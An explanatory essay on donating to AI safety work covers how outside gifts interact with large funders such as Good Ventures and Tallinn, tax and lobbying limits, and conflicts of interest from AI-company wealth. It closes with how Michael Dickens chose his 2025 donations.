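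Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a group that a funder would otherwise have supported, and the funder spends the money it saves on its next project. If the group produces 10 units of benefit per $100,000 and the next project produces 4, her gift adds 4 units. If there was only a 70% chance that the funder would have supported the group, her gift is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10, or 5.8 units. She would do more good by giving to a group that produces 7 units per $100,000 and that the funder would never support. The problem is worse for a donor who disagrees with the funder, because the money she frees may go to a project that she thinks increases the risk.

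Funders who know about displacement may each wait for another to pay, which delays the grant. Lightcone Commons tries to prevent this by splitting the cost of a project among the funders who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is giving $12 million and another $3 million, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 of a $100,000 grant, so neither gains much by waiting.

Sometimes a gift attracts money instead. Many groups want to limit the share of their income that comes from Good Ventures. If a group's limit is half, each $100,000 it receives from elsewhere lets Good Ventures add another $100,000. With the same numbers, the group then does 20 units of extra work. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its $100,000 on something worth 4 units, so the outside donor has added 16.

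Tallinn's matching pledges work in a similar way. About $9.7 million of the money recommended in 2025 depended on the groups raising money from other donors. A donor whose $1,000 unlocks another $1,000 from Tallinn should count only the difference between what Tallinn's money does there and what it would have done otherwise.

### The claim that outside donors get two to five times as much

Coefficient Giving says it typically offers outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant, and the example shows how that could be true. A group that produces 10 units per $100,000 is two and a half times as cost-effective as a marginal grant that produces 4. With the matching effect, a gift to that group is four times as cost-effective as the marginal grant.

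Coefficient Giving offers two reasons for a multiple like this. First, Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Second, some groups need money from varied sources, either to depend less on one funder or because the source affects who will listen to them. For example, a group that lobbies European governments is more credible if it has European donors.

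Coefficient Giving's other two reasons don't explain the multiple. The first is that philanthropists gave roughly 20 times as much to fight climate change as to AI safety. That may be a reason to give to AI safety, but it applies equally to Good Ventures' next grant. The second is that other funders can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. Funders who do their own research can, but a donor who takes her list of grants from Coefficient Giving relies on the judgement that needs correcting.

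Coefficient Giving had an incentive to report a large number, since more donors would mean more money for its staff to direct. But making the claim also meant admitting that its main funder, Good Ventures, was passing over very good grants, which makes the claim a little more believable. Coefficient Giving published neither the calculation nor the list of grants. Outsiders could check the claim better if it later disclosed which recommendations outside donors had turned down and whether someone else funded them. If Good Ventures often did, it could have funded those grants all along.

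Even if accurate, the multiple only compares outside grants with Good Ventures' next grant. If that next grant lowers risk at $1 billion per basis point, a grant five times as good costs $200 million per basis point, twice the $100 million Zhang was willing to pay. The multiple will also change. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, so Good Ventures' next grant may now achieve less, which would raise the multiple without improving the outside grants. If many new donors fund the outside grants, the multiple will shrink.

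### What some dollars can do and others can't

In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but charities may not support political candidates and can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Under a spending test that most charities can choose, a charity with a budget of $2 million may spend $250,000 a year on lobbying, and the largest may spend no more than $1 million. Social welfare organisations, another kind of nonprofit, can lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction.

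If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents in tax per dollar, giving $100,000 to a charity costs her $65,000. A lobbying group would get only $65,000 for the same cost, so it has to do over one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. A donor who has already put money in a foundation or a donor-advised fund has taken the deduction and can't redirect the money to political groups. Lobbying groups may therefore still be short of money after the AI fortunes arrive.

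The law caps how much each person can give to a candidate, which favours many modest donors over one billionaire. Similar caps apply to some political committees. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Michael Dickens that because of these caps, its best opportunities depended on small donors, however well funded the rest of the organisation was.

Some groups refuse some donations to protect their independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. METR said it has been much stricter in practice. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies, while MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees. A dollar from someone with no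 ties to the industry is therefore worth more to METR than to a group that can also accept Anthropic's money.

These rules don't remove every connection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 of Tallinn's money for METR in 2025. Tallinn had led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. An investor is less involved in the company's decisions than an employee, but both get richer when it succeeds.

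### Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

People who own shares in AI companies may, without bad intent, prefer safety work that lets the companies carry on. Transformer expects groups that run tests for Anthropic's safety policy or do alignment research to gain most from its employees' donations, and groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to get little. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's latest revision, has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review it.

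This can distort the field without anyone giving an order. Suppose two groups each have $5 million. One helps companies test their models, and the other wants a legal halt to development. New donors then give $45 million to the first and $5 million to the second. Both have grown, but the first is now five times as large. It can hire most of the new researchers and talk to far more politicians, and outsiders may conclude that most experts think testing is enough.

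There are good replies to this objection. Many of these employees worried about AI before they joined Anthropic and may be funding what they already believed in. They also know more about the technology than most donors. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, warns about paying people to hold you accountable, but he would still be very enthusiastic if the employees used their money to improve their own industry. Employees can also sell their shares before giving, which weakens their financial interest in the company, though not their friendships there. Other donors can support the groups that Anthropic's staff avoid.

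Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone can't establish that motive, since a funder might also think that protests don't work. Better evidence would be whether, over several years, groups that call for binding limits on AI grow more slowly than groups of similar quality that don't. Most of the new money hasn't reached anyone yet, so the worry is still a prediction.

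### One funder's blind spots

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million in 2025 was about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. When one funder is that much larger than the next, a good project can fail because a few people misjudged it. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of missing a good but unusual project. The chance that five funders all miss it is only 8% if they judge independently, but 60% if they all rely on the same adviser.

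The funders in this field are not fully independent of one another. In 2023 the heads of the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund also worked for Open Philanthropy. EA Funds announced that year that both heads planned to step down from the funds to separate the organisations. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund. One reader of the closing announcement thought that many grants would inevitably go to the evaluators' friends and former colleagues, and that this was acceptable if everyone recognised it.

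Having more funders also raises the chance that one of them makes a harmful grant. If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a project that would increase existential risk, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A process like Tallinn's, in which one enthusiast can be enough to get a project funded, finds more neglected projects but is also more likely to make this mistake. Additional funders are therefore most useful for work that may fail but is unlikely to backfire. When a project is more likely to backfire, a donor has good reason to ask why the others declined.

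### How Michael Dickens chose in 2025

Dickens looked for a grantmaker he could rely on and didn't find one. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he explains that he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He trusted the Survival and Flourishing Fund most, but its only guidance for individual donors is a list of groups that could use more money. So he reviewed the policy organisations himself, though he said he wasn't qualified to.

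He wanted to make a global ban on superintelligent AI more likely, one that would last until someone proved such AI safe. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and thought no existing plan was good, including his own. A ban seemed less bad to him than the alternatives, though he admitted he had no strong argument for this. He still supported milder rules, such as protection for whistleblowers, partly because he might be wrong about the rules' chances of success.

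Most of Dickens's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, so he ranked tax-deductible groups separately. He liked MIRI, which had been among his top choices ten years earlier, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates the dangerous abilities of AI systems to policymakers. Tallinn was matching donations to both, but Dickens still planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which had no match. It organised peaceful protests and letter-writing campaigns to Congress, and he believed nobody else was running such campaigns. It was also small and had no grantmaker support.

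Dickens's gift to PauseAI US probably displaced very little other money, since no large funder was about to pay. The lack of large funders is also a warning, because professional grantmakers had presumably heard of the group and not funded it. Dickens thought they were wrong. He had reviewed the research on protests and found better evidence than he expected that large, peaceful ones help, but no good evidence on small ones, which are the kind PauseAI US holds. He also counted the lack of visible results over the previous year slightly against the group. He thought most of the value came from a small chance that the protests would grow a great deal.

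He also preferred groups that loudly say preventing extinction is their priority. This helps donors avoid groups that will drift towards other aims, but a sincere group can still be ineffective. He judged lobbying groups harder to assess than protests, because most information about their results comes from the lobbyists themselves. By late October he still had too many questions about the groups whose donors get no tax deduction, so he published his decision without ranking them, though he tentatively favoured ControlAI, which campaigns for a pause.

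Few donors will spend that long on a decision, and doing so for a $1,000 gift would make little sense. Lightcone Commons normally charges a total of 5%, which would be $50 on that gift and $2,000 on Dickens's. Other people can also copy an individual's research for free. One reader told Dickens that his posts had inspired much of the reader's giving, almost $30,000 in a year, of which 70% went to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade.
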